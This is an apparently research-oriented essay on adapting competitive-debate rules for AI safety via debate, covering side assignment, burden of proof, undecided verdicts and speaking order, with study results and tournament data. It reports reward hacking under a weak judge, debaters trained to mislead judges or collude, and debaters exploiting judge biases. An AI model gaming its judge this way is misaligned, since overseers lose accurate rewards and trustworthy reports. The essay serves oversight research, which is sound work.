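# Rules from competitive debate in AI safety via debate

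## What AI debate and competitive debate each try to achieve

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who knows less than either of them and may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, which receives a reward. The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways of supervising AI that keep working as the systems become more capable than their supervisors. In competitive debate, which is much older, students argue for and against a motion in front of a judge, under rules that tournament organisers have revised for decades. The two activities look so alike that someone designing AI debates might hope to reuse these rules unchanged, but whether that is wise depends first on what each activity is for.

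### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, addressed a gap in how people train AI. On easy tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. On harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognize a good performance. On still harder tasks, a person can look at an answer and not know whether it is right, because any flaw in it is too subtle to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong too, and then somebody has to point that out, and so on. In a debate, two opponents continue this exchange until they reach something the judge can decide.

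In AI debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads everything and names the winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other.

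Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no reply that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Switching to Hawaii would not have helped Alice, because Bob only had to name a better place than Alaska. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, rather than listing the merits of each place. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters chose their strongest reply at each step.

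AI debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, honesty is the winning strategy. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. For instance, a judge who already believes a falsehood may not be open to any refutation.

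In their first test, which used no language, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the programs chose to reveal, four or six in total. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could misreport a pixel. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the programs debated with six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the experimenters let the dishonest program try all nine false digits and keep the best result. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

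Much of that success depended on a rule that both sides announce their digit before revealing any pixels. When the liar could instead wait and choose whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels had come to suggest, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This was a toy experiment, and its debaters searched through possible moves instead of learning to argue. Still, a small change in procedure removed a large part of the honest program's advantage, which is a fair reason to study procedure closely.

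### Training with debate, and debating at the time of use

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Copies of one model argue against each other in self-play, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward, which changes the model's behavior over many debates. After training, a user who asks a question needs only the answer the model would have opened with, without a debate.

One can also skip the training and simply hold a debate whenever a hard question comes up. The debate then helps the judge with that question and leaves the debaters as they were. (A separate line of work, also called "debate", has several models discuss a problem and vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sets it apart from debate before a judge, and the voting kind plays no part in what follows.)

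Debate without training has had mixed results. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts, early experiments in 2022 used short debates over reading-comprehension questions and failed to make judges more accurate. A 2023 study let debaters see a source text hidden from the judge and found that debate had an advantage over consultancy. In consultancy, the usual comparison, one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it.

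The clearest evidence so far on debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model acting as judge and providing the reward. They kept the answer key out of training so that they could use it to detect when the model had misled the judge. When the model was trained alone, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a proposer-critic debate, in which one copy of the model offers a solution and another attacks it, the judge continued to distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key.

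Two percentage points is not much. Kenton and colleagues argue that it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. People would want debate for tasks with no answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

The distinction matters when choosing rules because a rule that works well with debaters who have never seen it can fail with debaters who have had a whole training run to find a way around it.

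### How much an opponent could add

Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for wanting an opponent, which they borrowed from the mathematics of computational difficulty. It involves two classes of yes-or-no problems:

- NP contains the problems where, if the answer is yes, a short proof exists that a quick check can confirm.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it has to run.

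"Short", "quick" and "modest" here refer to polynomial limits, meaning the quantity grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most specialists believe it is far larger.

If a quick checking procedure, H, replaces the human judge, a single AI can argue for a yes answer to question q by offering a proof x for H to check. This settles questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then answer x with any objection y, the first debater needs an x that survives every objection, so the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal debaters can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, even though the judge still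 runs only one quick check at the end.

For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, a total the judge can't verify by hand. She also states how many are in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no error to identify. Much of the theory of AI debate depends on recursion, which means continuing a debate on one disputed part of an argument, then on a part of that part, until the judge can check it directly.

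Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final check. It also suits questions that can be split into separate parts. For example, a count of primes is the sum of the counts over smaller ranges, so an error in the total must come from one of those ranges. The case for a new tax or a medical treatment usually combines many weak pieces of evidence, and Irving and colleagues were unsure whether focusing on one piece gives the right result in such cases.

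### Two tournament formats

In American policy debate, two teams of two debate a resolution calling for a change of policy. The affirmative team supports the resolution, and the negative team opposes it. The resolution stays the same for a whole season, so the teams arrive with a lot of research. Each debater gives one long constructive speech and one shorter rebuttal. Snider explains in *A Policy Debate* that debaters build positions in their constructives and argue over who is winning them in their rebuttals. An opponent questions the speaker after each constructive. The times below come from the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) for schools and from the standing rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026) for colleges.

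| Stage | High school (minutes) | College (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the negative | 3 | 3 |
| First negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the affirmative | 3 | 3 |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the negative | 3 | 3 |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Cross-examination by the affirmative | 3 | 3 |
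| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Preparation time for each team | 8 | 10 |

British Parliamentary debating is the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), the largest debating tournament in the world. Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams on each side of the motion, and the judges rank the teams from first to fourth. A team therefore competes against the other team on its own side as well as its opponents. Teams learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate, and during that time partners may consult only each other. Every speech lasts seven minutes.

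| Order | Speaker | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prime Minister | Opening Government |
| 2 | Opposition Leader | Opening Opposition |
| 3 | Deputy Prime Minister | Opening Government |
| 4 | Deputy Opposition Leader | Opening Opposition |
| 5 | Government Member | Closing Government |
| 6 | Opposition Member | Closing Opposition |
| 7 | Government Whip | Closing Government |
| 8 | Opposition Whip | Closing Opposition |

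Between the first and the sixth minute of a speech, opponents may stand and offer a point of information, an interjection of up to 15 seconds. The speaker chooses which to accept and should take at least one. There is no separate period for questions. These details come from the World Universities Debating Championships' (WUDC) *Debating and Judging Manual*, which senior judges first compiled for the 2015 championships in Malaysia. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021, and later organisers have amended it, most recently for 2026.

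Between them the two formats supply most of the rules that an AI debate might borrow:

- The organisers decide who argues which side, and the wording of the motion settles what each side has to prove.
- A timetable fixes who speaks first and who speaks last.
- Closing speeches may not contain new arguments. The WUDC manual forbids them to the two whips, and policy debaters by custom keep them out of rebuttals.
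- Under the concession rule, a claim that the opponent leaves unanswered counts as true for the decision.
- Every speech has a maximum length.
- Opponents may question a speaker and ask to see the evidence behind a claim.
- Judges decide on what the debaters said and keep their own opinions and expertise out of it.

### What a verdict is for

A tournament has to find out which team debates better, and it is also supposed to benefit the students. The conduct policy of the National Debate Tournament lists the activity's goals as "education and personal growth". Neither purpose requires the judge to reach the truth about the resolution. In American high-school policy debate, every team argues both sides of the same resolution, so a team that wins every round must have won at least once while defending the weaker side. This is not considered a defect. It would be a defect if the true side always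 won, because the draw for sides would then decide every round. The WUDC manual similarly warns that if judges followed their own views, one side of a debate could become much harder to win from.

The organiser of a debate competition hopes a team's chances will be about even whichever side it draws, while the overseer of an AI debate wants the side with the correct answer to win every time. I doubt any other difference between the two activities matters as much for the choice of rules.

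The National Debate Tournament's rule for slow judges shows how much the aims of competitive debate and AI debate differ. A judge must name either the affirmative or the negative as the sole winner within two hours and 45 minutes of the official start of a preliminary round. After that, a coin toss permanently decides the result. This is sensible for a tournament with a schedule to keep, but a coin toss gives an overseer no information about whether an answer is correct. Irving and colleagues would also have the judge reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and argues successfully for that admission, which would be of little use in a tournament.

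Debaters in both tournaments and AI debate win by persuading a judge, and tournament rules also value reasoning. Under the WUDC manual, teams win by being persuasive about what their side has to prove, and judges must imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who is well informed, open-minded and not swayed by sophistry. The standard in training slides from WSDC, the world championships for schools, is likewise which team persuaded best "by reasoned argument". An overseer of an AI debate would want such a judge, but the WUDC manual acknowledges that this voter is unlike most real people, and perhaps unlike any. Tournaments can tolerate the difference between the ideal judge and the actual one, but training in AI debate pushes the debaters to find and exploit it.

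Irving and colleagues noted two more ways their proposal differs from competitive debate. Their debaters choose what to argue for, so none has to defend a falsehood, and a debater can win by showing one real flaw in the opponent's argument. In 2026 a former competitive debater proposed policy debate as a reference for AI debate. Two others, who had run experiments on AI debate, replied that we can learn more from the human formats about how debate fails than about how to make it work. How much carries over has to be judged separately for each rule.

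In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had no word limit. Its speeches grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left the critic without room to explain a sound objection. Every rule on the list can be assessed in the same way, by asking whether it raises judge accuracy (the share of debates in which the verdict matches the correct answer), what it teaches a debater trained under it, how much computation and judge time it takes, and whether it keeps debaters from making good arguments.

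## Assigning sides and the burden of proof

Debaters at a tournament do not pick their side. At the world championships, the organisers publish the draw along with the motion, and a team may have to oppose a motion it believes in. Anyone designing an AI debate must decide whether to assign sides the same way, which can mean ordering a debater to defend a wrong answer. The designer must also decide how much each side has to prove and who wins if neither side proves enough.

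### Burden and presumption

A burden of proof is what a side has to establish to win. A presumption decides the case when the side with the burden fails to meet it. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden and the court presumes innocence, so a jury that remains in doubt acquits. American policy debate traditionally follows the same pattern. The affirmative proposes a change and has to show that it is worth making. If at the end the judge sees no reason to prefer either side, the negative wins and the existing policy stands.

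In British Parliamentary debating, the opposition also has a burden of proof. The 2015 edition of the WUDC manual gives the example of a motion to prioritise law-abiding citizens for vaccination in major epidemics. The government teams must defend that priority in major epidemics but not at other times, and they need not argue for refusing the vaccine to criminals. The opposition teams must show that the policy is wrong, but they can accept that law-abiding citizens should come first in some other matters.

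Teams often try to make their opponents prove more than this. Under the manual, a burden has to come from the motion or from an argument that a team has chosen to make, and a team cannot create one just by asserting that it exists. Suppose the motion is that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy, and the opposition argues that assassination breaks international law. The government agrees, but argues that illegal acts can still be legitimate. The opposition now has to show that illegality matters to legitimacy, because its argument depends on that, and further proof that assassination is illegal does not help its case.

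AI debate should adopt this rule almost unchanged. A debater with a weak case can always say that its opponent has failed to rule out some remote possibility. An experienced tournament judge will often see that the possibility is remote, but the judge of an AI debate knows less than the debaters and may not. The judge's instructions can set out before the debate what each answer requires. A debater who claims that the opponent must prove more should then have to argue for that claim, and the opponent can contest it.

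### Freedom to choose

Irving and colleagues had two reasons for letting debaters choose what they argue for instead of rewarding one debater for fooling the judge. Such a reward would require a designer to know in advance what counts as fooling the judge, which nobody knows on hard questions. It would also train a system to deceive.

Yet in their own digit experiment they told one program to lie, and they recommended the same for experiments with people. They built a website for a game where two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The players argue, and each may reveal a single pixel. A random draw forces one player to lie, because if they could choose sides, both might tell the truth out of habit, and nobody would learn whether lies succeed. In informal games, lying proved extremely difficult. For instance, a liar who explains away the cat's green eye as a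 blade of grass has to explain why there is no green above or below it.

Researchers therefore have their own reason for assigning sides, to test whether an honest argument beats the best available lie. The main experiments of 2023 and 2024 all assigned sides.

### Three experiments with assigned sides

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as stand-ins for capable AI debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Each question was about a short science-fiction story and had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and a random draw decided who defended which. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. After each round, the judge could ask questions or tell a debater what they still had to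 prove. The judge then either continued the debate, for a small points penalty, or ended it by giving a probability for each answer.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person defended an answer that was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly.

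Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skill would help honest debaters make fewer such mistakes and help dishonest consultants hide more, though they accept that dishonest debaters would improve as well. The comparison was imperfectly controlled, since the consultancies began months after the debates and the group of participants had changed. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the debaters. One reason was that GPT-4 lied badly. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

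Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same collection of stories. They too assigned the answers and hid the story from the judge, and they ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

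| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In both studies the judge's main handicap was not having read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* whether debate also helps a judge that has all the information but reasons less well. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued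 for assigned answers, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but results were mixed when it was compared with a judge answering alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat answering alone for all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the article worked best. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped mid-strength judges slightly or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, was less accurate with debate than alone. Much of the gain in the earlier studies may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise see.

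### The objection to the consultancy baseline

In all three studies the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and critics object that this makes debate look better than it is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compare the finding to showing that a judge does better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had already conceded that this kind of consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

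Judge accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant defends the right answer. If accuracy is *h* when the consultant defends the right answer and *w* when the consultant defends the wrong one, the studies report the average, (*h* + *w*)/2, because they assign each side half the time. With a consultant who is right with probability *p*, accuracy would instead be *ph* + (1 − *p*)*w*. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so *w* was 60%, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that *h* was about 88%. If the consultants had been right 90% of the time and the judges had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly higher than the 84% for debate.

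The opposite danger is that if the AI chooses its answer freely and is usually right, overall accuracy mostly measures the AI. A judge who always believed such a consultant would have scored 90%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so on such questions OpenTrust would beat any protocol with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

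The 50/50 consultant was meant to show what happens when the AI is wrong, which an overseer needs to know. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. Only the 50% error rate is artificial, and reporting *h* and *w* separately would remove most of that problem.

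Part of the gap that Khan and colleagues found has another explanation. Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in their study accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Such a judge will score close to 50% however good the arguments are. A follow-up study led by Samuel Arnesen therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Debate was still the only method in which stronger AI speakers made the judge significantly more accurate.

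Others changed the baseline, in one case to double consultancy, which gives the judge a separate consultant for each answer. The judge hears both sides, but the consultants do not respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it the strongest baseline they tried. Comparing debate with double consultancy separates the benefit of rebuttal from the benefit of hearing both sides.

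Roger (2024) proposed in *Open consultancy* to let the AI choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the AI can argue more convincingly for the truth than for the falsehood, even one that would like to deceive gets more reward for telling the truth. A commenter on the post doubted the premise. An AI could give a non-expert a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and an equally plausible one that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of them has nothing to compare it with. If the false case is more convincing, free choice is worse than random assignment, because the AI will argue the false side every time instead of half the time.

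Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a measure that does not depend on how often the AI lies. It is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer after an AI has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, and any positive number means that the AI does better by arguing for the true answer. On 100 school mathematics problems, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored below a judge working alone. The test was small and used a single judge model, but it suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy does not come only from the 50/50 rule. The 2024 results remain more worrying on the separate question of whether debate beats a judge working alone when nothing is hidden.

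### Letting one debater choose

In a second design, one debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it. This is close to policy debate, where the affirmative chooses a plan and the negative attacks it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) called it open debate and compared it with open consultancy, where a single AI picks an answer and nobody opposes it. They reused their existing debates, treating as the chooser whichever debater was defending the answer the model gave when asked directly. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

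In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to believe the AI whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Since most choices were right, rejecting them had a large effect on overall accuracy. Open consultancy had the higher overall accuracy on tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was roughly as accurate with debate as with open consultancy, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

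Catching wrong answers probably matters more for training than the totals suggest, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them. But these AIs were not trained to win, and their "choice" was simply what they believed. In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger said he most wanted to see an experiment that trained a consultant to convince. Such a consultant might keep arguing for what it believes or switch to whatever is easiest to argue.

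When opposition is compulsory, the opponent must attack the first answer even if it is right. A third design, a proposer-critic debate, avoids this by letting the critic agree, whereas the critic in the 2026 training run always attacked. Agreement is hard to score, though. Irving and colleagues warned against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because they could then collude on false statements that sound consistent.

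One solution is to penalize the critic for agreeing, but less than for losing. Suppose the critic gains 1 point if it objects and the judge rejects the proposal, and loses 1 if it objects and the judge accepts. If it agrees, it loses *k* points, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and the proposer gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. A critic with a chance *q* of persuading the judge expects 2*q* − 1 points from objecting, so it should object whenever *q* is greater than (1 − *k*)/2. At *k* = 0, it objects only if it is more likely than not to win. At *k* = 0.5, it objects if it has better than a one-in-four chance. At *k* = 1, agreeing is as bad as losing, so the rule again amounts to compulsory opposition.

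The designer can therefore choose how readily the critic objects. A low *k* spares the judge weak objections but lets the critic leave out errors that are hard to explain. *q* is the chance of persuading the judge, which may differ from the chance that the objection is sound, so a critic facing a gullible judge will still attack correct work.

### What assigned sides teach

If two debaters choose their own sides, they may agree on a wrong answer, and nobody will expose it. This is most likely when they are copies of one model and share its mistakes. Assigning sides gives one debater the job of objecting but does not guarantee that it will make a real effort. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this as a limitation of simple debate, which assumes that both debaters will really oppose each other.

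A drawback of assigning sides is that debaters practice defending falsehoods. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described self-play training in which two copies of a model each wrote an argument for an assigned answer about a story. The reward was the margin by which the judge preferred that answer. One of the two answers was always wrong, so half of the arguments defended a falsehood and received a higher reward the more they misled the judge. Before training began, the team had checked that the model would not refuse to argue for wrong answers. The judge, which trained alongside the debaters on the correct answers, improved from 73.1% to 77.7%, which is reassuring because it kept up with the debaters even as they were trained to argue for false answers.

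There is also an argument for training good liars. Michael and colleagues warn that if only models trained to be honest play the dishonest side, the strongest lies may go undiscovered until much more capable systems find them, and by then honest debaters will have had no practice answering them. This is a good reason to assign sides in tests, with models that nobody will deploy, but a weaker reason to do so when training the model that people will use.

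Assigning sides also requires a question with two candidate answers, one of them right. A research report or a long program may have no such pair, and Michael said in his talk that researchers had done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model. A critic that only has to find a flaw does not need a correct alternative. For these reasons, it seems best to let the proposer choose which answer to defend during training and let the critic agree, but with a penalty for doing so, while keeping the tournament practice of assigning sides at random for testing the protocol and training its judge.

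### When the judge is undecided

A debate still needs an outcome when the judge cannot tell who is right. The judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). Under a presumption against the proposer, like the one in policy debate, the judge rejects the answer whenever in doubt, which reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A presumption in the proposer's favour, under which the answer stands unless the critic proves a flaw, has the opposite effect.

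The burden of proof should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If a false acceptance does harm *A* and a false rejection does harm *R*, a judge who thinks the answer is right with probability *p* should accept it when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If accepting a faulty piece of security software is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the threshold is 90%.

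Such thresholds only work if the judge's probabilities match how often the judge is right. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. An overseer who set a 95% threshold for those judges would let through more than twice as many errors as intended.

A third possibility is to give no verdict. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham's draft plan for debate research at Anthropic and New York University, which Radhakrishnan quotes, lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. Khan and colleagues measured the effect of similar caution by discarding human verdicts with less than 75% confidence. This left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% on the full set to 94% on those that remained. Out of 100 questions, that means setting aside 35, on which the judges' best guess would have been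 right about 27 times and wrong about eight. Setting them aside is worthwhile if a person can look into them, but not if they are simply discarded.

Each default also changes the debaters' incentives. If doubt counts against the proposer, a critic can win by confusing the judge, without finding an error. If doubt counts in the proposer's favour, the proposer gains from being hard to follow. If an undecided debate scores zero for both, the losing side has a reason to confuse the judge, because a draw is better than a defeat. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for successfully arguing that a question is too hard, but admitted that this can go wrong in two ways, only one of which an overseer could detect. It will be obvious if debaters plead ignorance all the time, but nobody may notice if a debater should have pleaded ignorance and its opponent could not show this.

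Policy debate can favour the negative because there is always an existing policy to keep. In an AI debate over whether to run a piece of code or approve a plan, the equivalent is to do nothing, and the presumption against change is worth adopting whenever doing nothing is safe. A question of fact has no such fallback, so neither answer should win by default. The judge should be able to report a probability and leave the question open.

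## Choosing the speaking order

A debater who speaks first can describe the question before the judge has heard anything else, while one who speaks after its opponent knows what it has to answer. Who gets each advantage depends on the speaking order, unless both sides write at the same time and see each other's speeches only afterwards.

### Alternation, reversal and simultaneous speeches

The simplest order is strict alternation, as in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. If both debaters give the same number of speeches, whoever speaks second also speaks last.

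In policy debate, the two sides alternate constructive speeches, then reverse the order for the rebuttals. The negative gives the last constructive and the first rebuttal, so the affirmative speaks both first and last in the debate. But the affirmative has to answer two negative speeches in a row in its first rebuttal. It has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument in high school, and six minutes to answer 15 in college.

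An AI debater has no partner, so two consecutive speeches from one side amount to one long speech. Excluding cross-examination, the high-school timetable therefore becomes seven alternating turns of 8, 8, 8, 13, 5, 5 and 5 minutes. The affirmative gets four turns and the negative three, but each side speaks for 26 minutes. A designer could copy this order by giving the side that starts one extra turn and setting the word limits so that the totals match.

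In Public Forum, another American school format, the order depends on a coin toss. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2017), the winner chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the loser makes the other choice. The debater Caspar Arbeeny considers speaking second the largest advantage a team can have in this format. *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)*, an article for coaches, argues that the two positions are closer to equal if judges require the second team to use its rebuttal to answer both the opposing case and the opposing rebuttal.

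### Win rates by side and position

Tournament results are less clear than debaters' advice. At the 2023 world universities championships, the nine preliminary rounds had 64 debates each, or 576 in all. A team earned three points for coming first, two for second, one for third and none for last, so a position that gave no advantage or disadvantage would average 1.5 points. The averages below come from the round-by-round figures in WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023).

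| Team | Speeches | Average points | Lowest and highest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | 1st and 3rd | 1.48 | 1.09–1.91 |
| Opening Opposition | 2nd and 4th | 1.75 | 1.38–2.22 |
| Closing Government | 5th and 7th | 1.32 | 1.06–1.67 |
| Closing Opposition | 6th and 8th | 1.45 | 1.27–1.75 |

If all four positions were equally good, each position's average score over 576 debates would fall within about 0.09 of 1.5 95% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Opening Opposition's lead or Closing Government's deficit. Closing Opposition, which gives the last speech, scored slightly below average.

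These gaps can't be attributed to speaking order alone. The closing teams have to find something new to say after the opening teams have used the obvious arguments. The motion also matters a great deal. When the motion was that Taiwan should pursue friendlier ties with China, opposition teams averaged 1.92 points and government teams 1.08. On a motion about favouring renters in housing policy, Opening Government did best. With only nine motions, a few that happen to favour the opposition can produce much of the overall gap.

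The world championships for schools have only two teams in each debate, so their results are easier to interpret. The proposition speaks first and also gives the final reply speech, much like the affirmative in policy debate. In the eight preliminary rounds recorded in WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025), the proposition won 120 of 230 debates, or 52%. This result is compatible with a true win rate of about 46% to 59%, so it rules out a very large advantage for the proposition but not a moderate one.

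The proposition's win rate on individual motions ranged from 31% to 66%. Tournament software can test whether such a result points to an unfair motion. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describes one such test, which starts by assuming the motion is fair. One of the eight schools motions, about the Catholic church in China, was imbalanced at the 5% level. But even if all eight motions had been fair, the chance of at least one such result would have been about one in three.

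Unlike human teams, two AI teams can debate the same motion again in a different order with no memory of the first debate, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of speaking order.

### Order effects on judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed the verdicts of 369 people who had each read an AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Despite its size, the study cannot show whether speaking order affects judges.

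The study used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If judges did better on the stories where it spoke first, the cause could be the speaking order, or those stories could be easier, and recruiting more participants would not show which. Liu and colleagues designed the experiment to test rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon, and the fixed order does not interfere with that test.

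Some evidence suggests that speaking order affects AI judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared alternating and simultaneous debates, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites it as evidence that alternating turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

Order also matters when AI models discuss a question without a judge, and the first speaker seems to have an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weak ones took turns speaking, then decided by majority vote. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral AI speaker. All three began further to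 the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had started.

These models were taking part in the discussion, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how a judge would react. Still, the evidence is mixed, so a designer can't correct for speaking order by giving one position a fixed handicap. It is safer to measure the effect in the protocol being used or to remove it.

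### Removing the effects of order

When both debaters write at once, neither can use the other's speech from the same round. The judge still has to read one speech first, so the order of speeches in the transcript also needs attention.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used two simultaneous rounds. Each debater wrote an opening speech, read the opponent's, and wrote a second. The judge then saw all four speeches, with the debater who appeared first chosen at random. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used three simultaneous rounds and swapped the arguments within each round, which turned 100 pairs of claims into 200 debates.

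Random placement makes the bias cancel out over many debates, but the bias still affects each verdict, which adds noise to a training reward. An AI judge can instead read every debate in both orders. If it gives an answer a 70% chance of being right when that answer's defender appears first and 50% when the defender appears second, the average is 60%. Reading both orders doubles the judging work but requires no extra speeches. If the verdict changes with the order, the overseer knows not to rely on it.

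To change which side speaks first in an alternating debate, the designer has to run the debate again. Swapping the speeches in the existing transcript would put replies before the speeches they answer.

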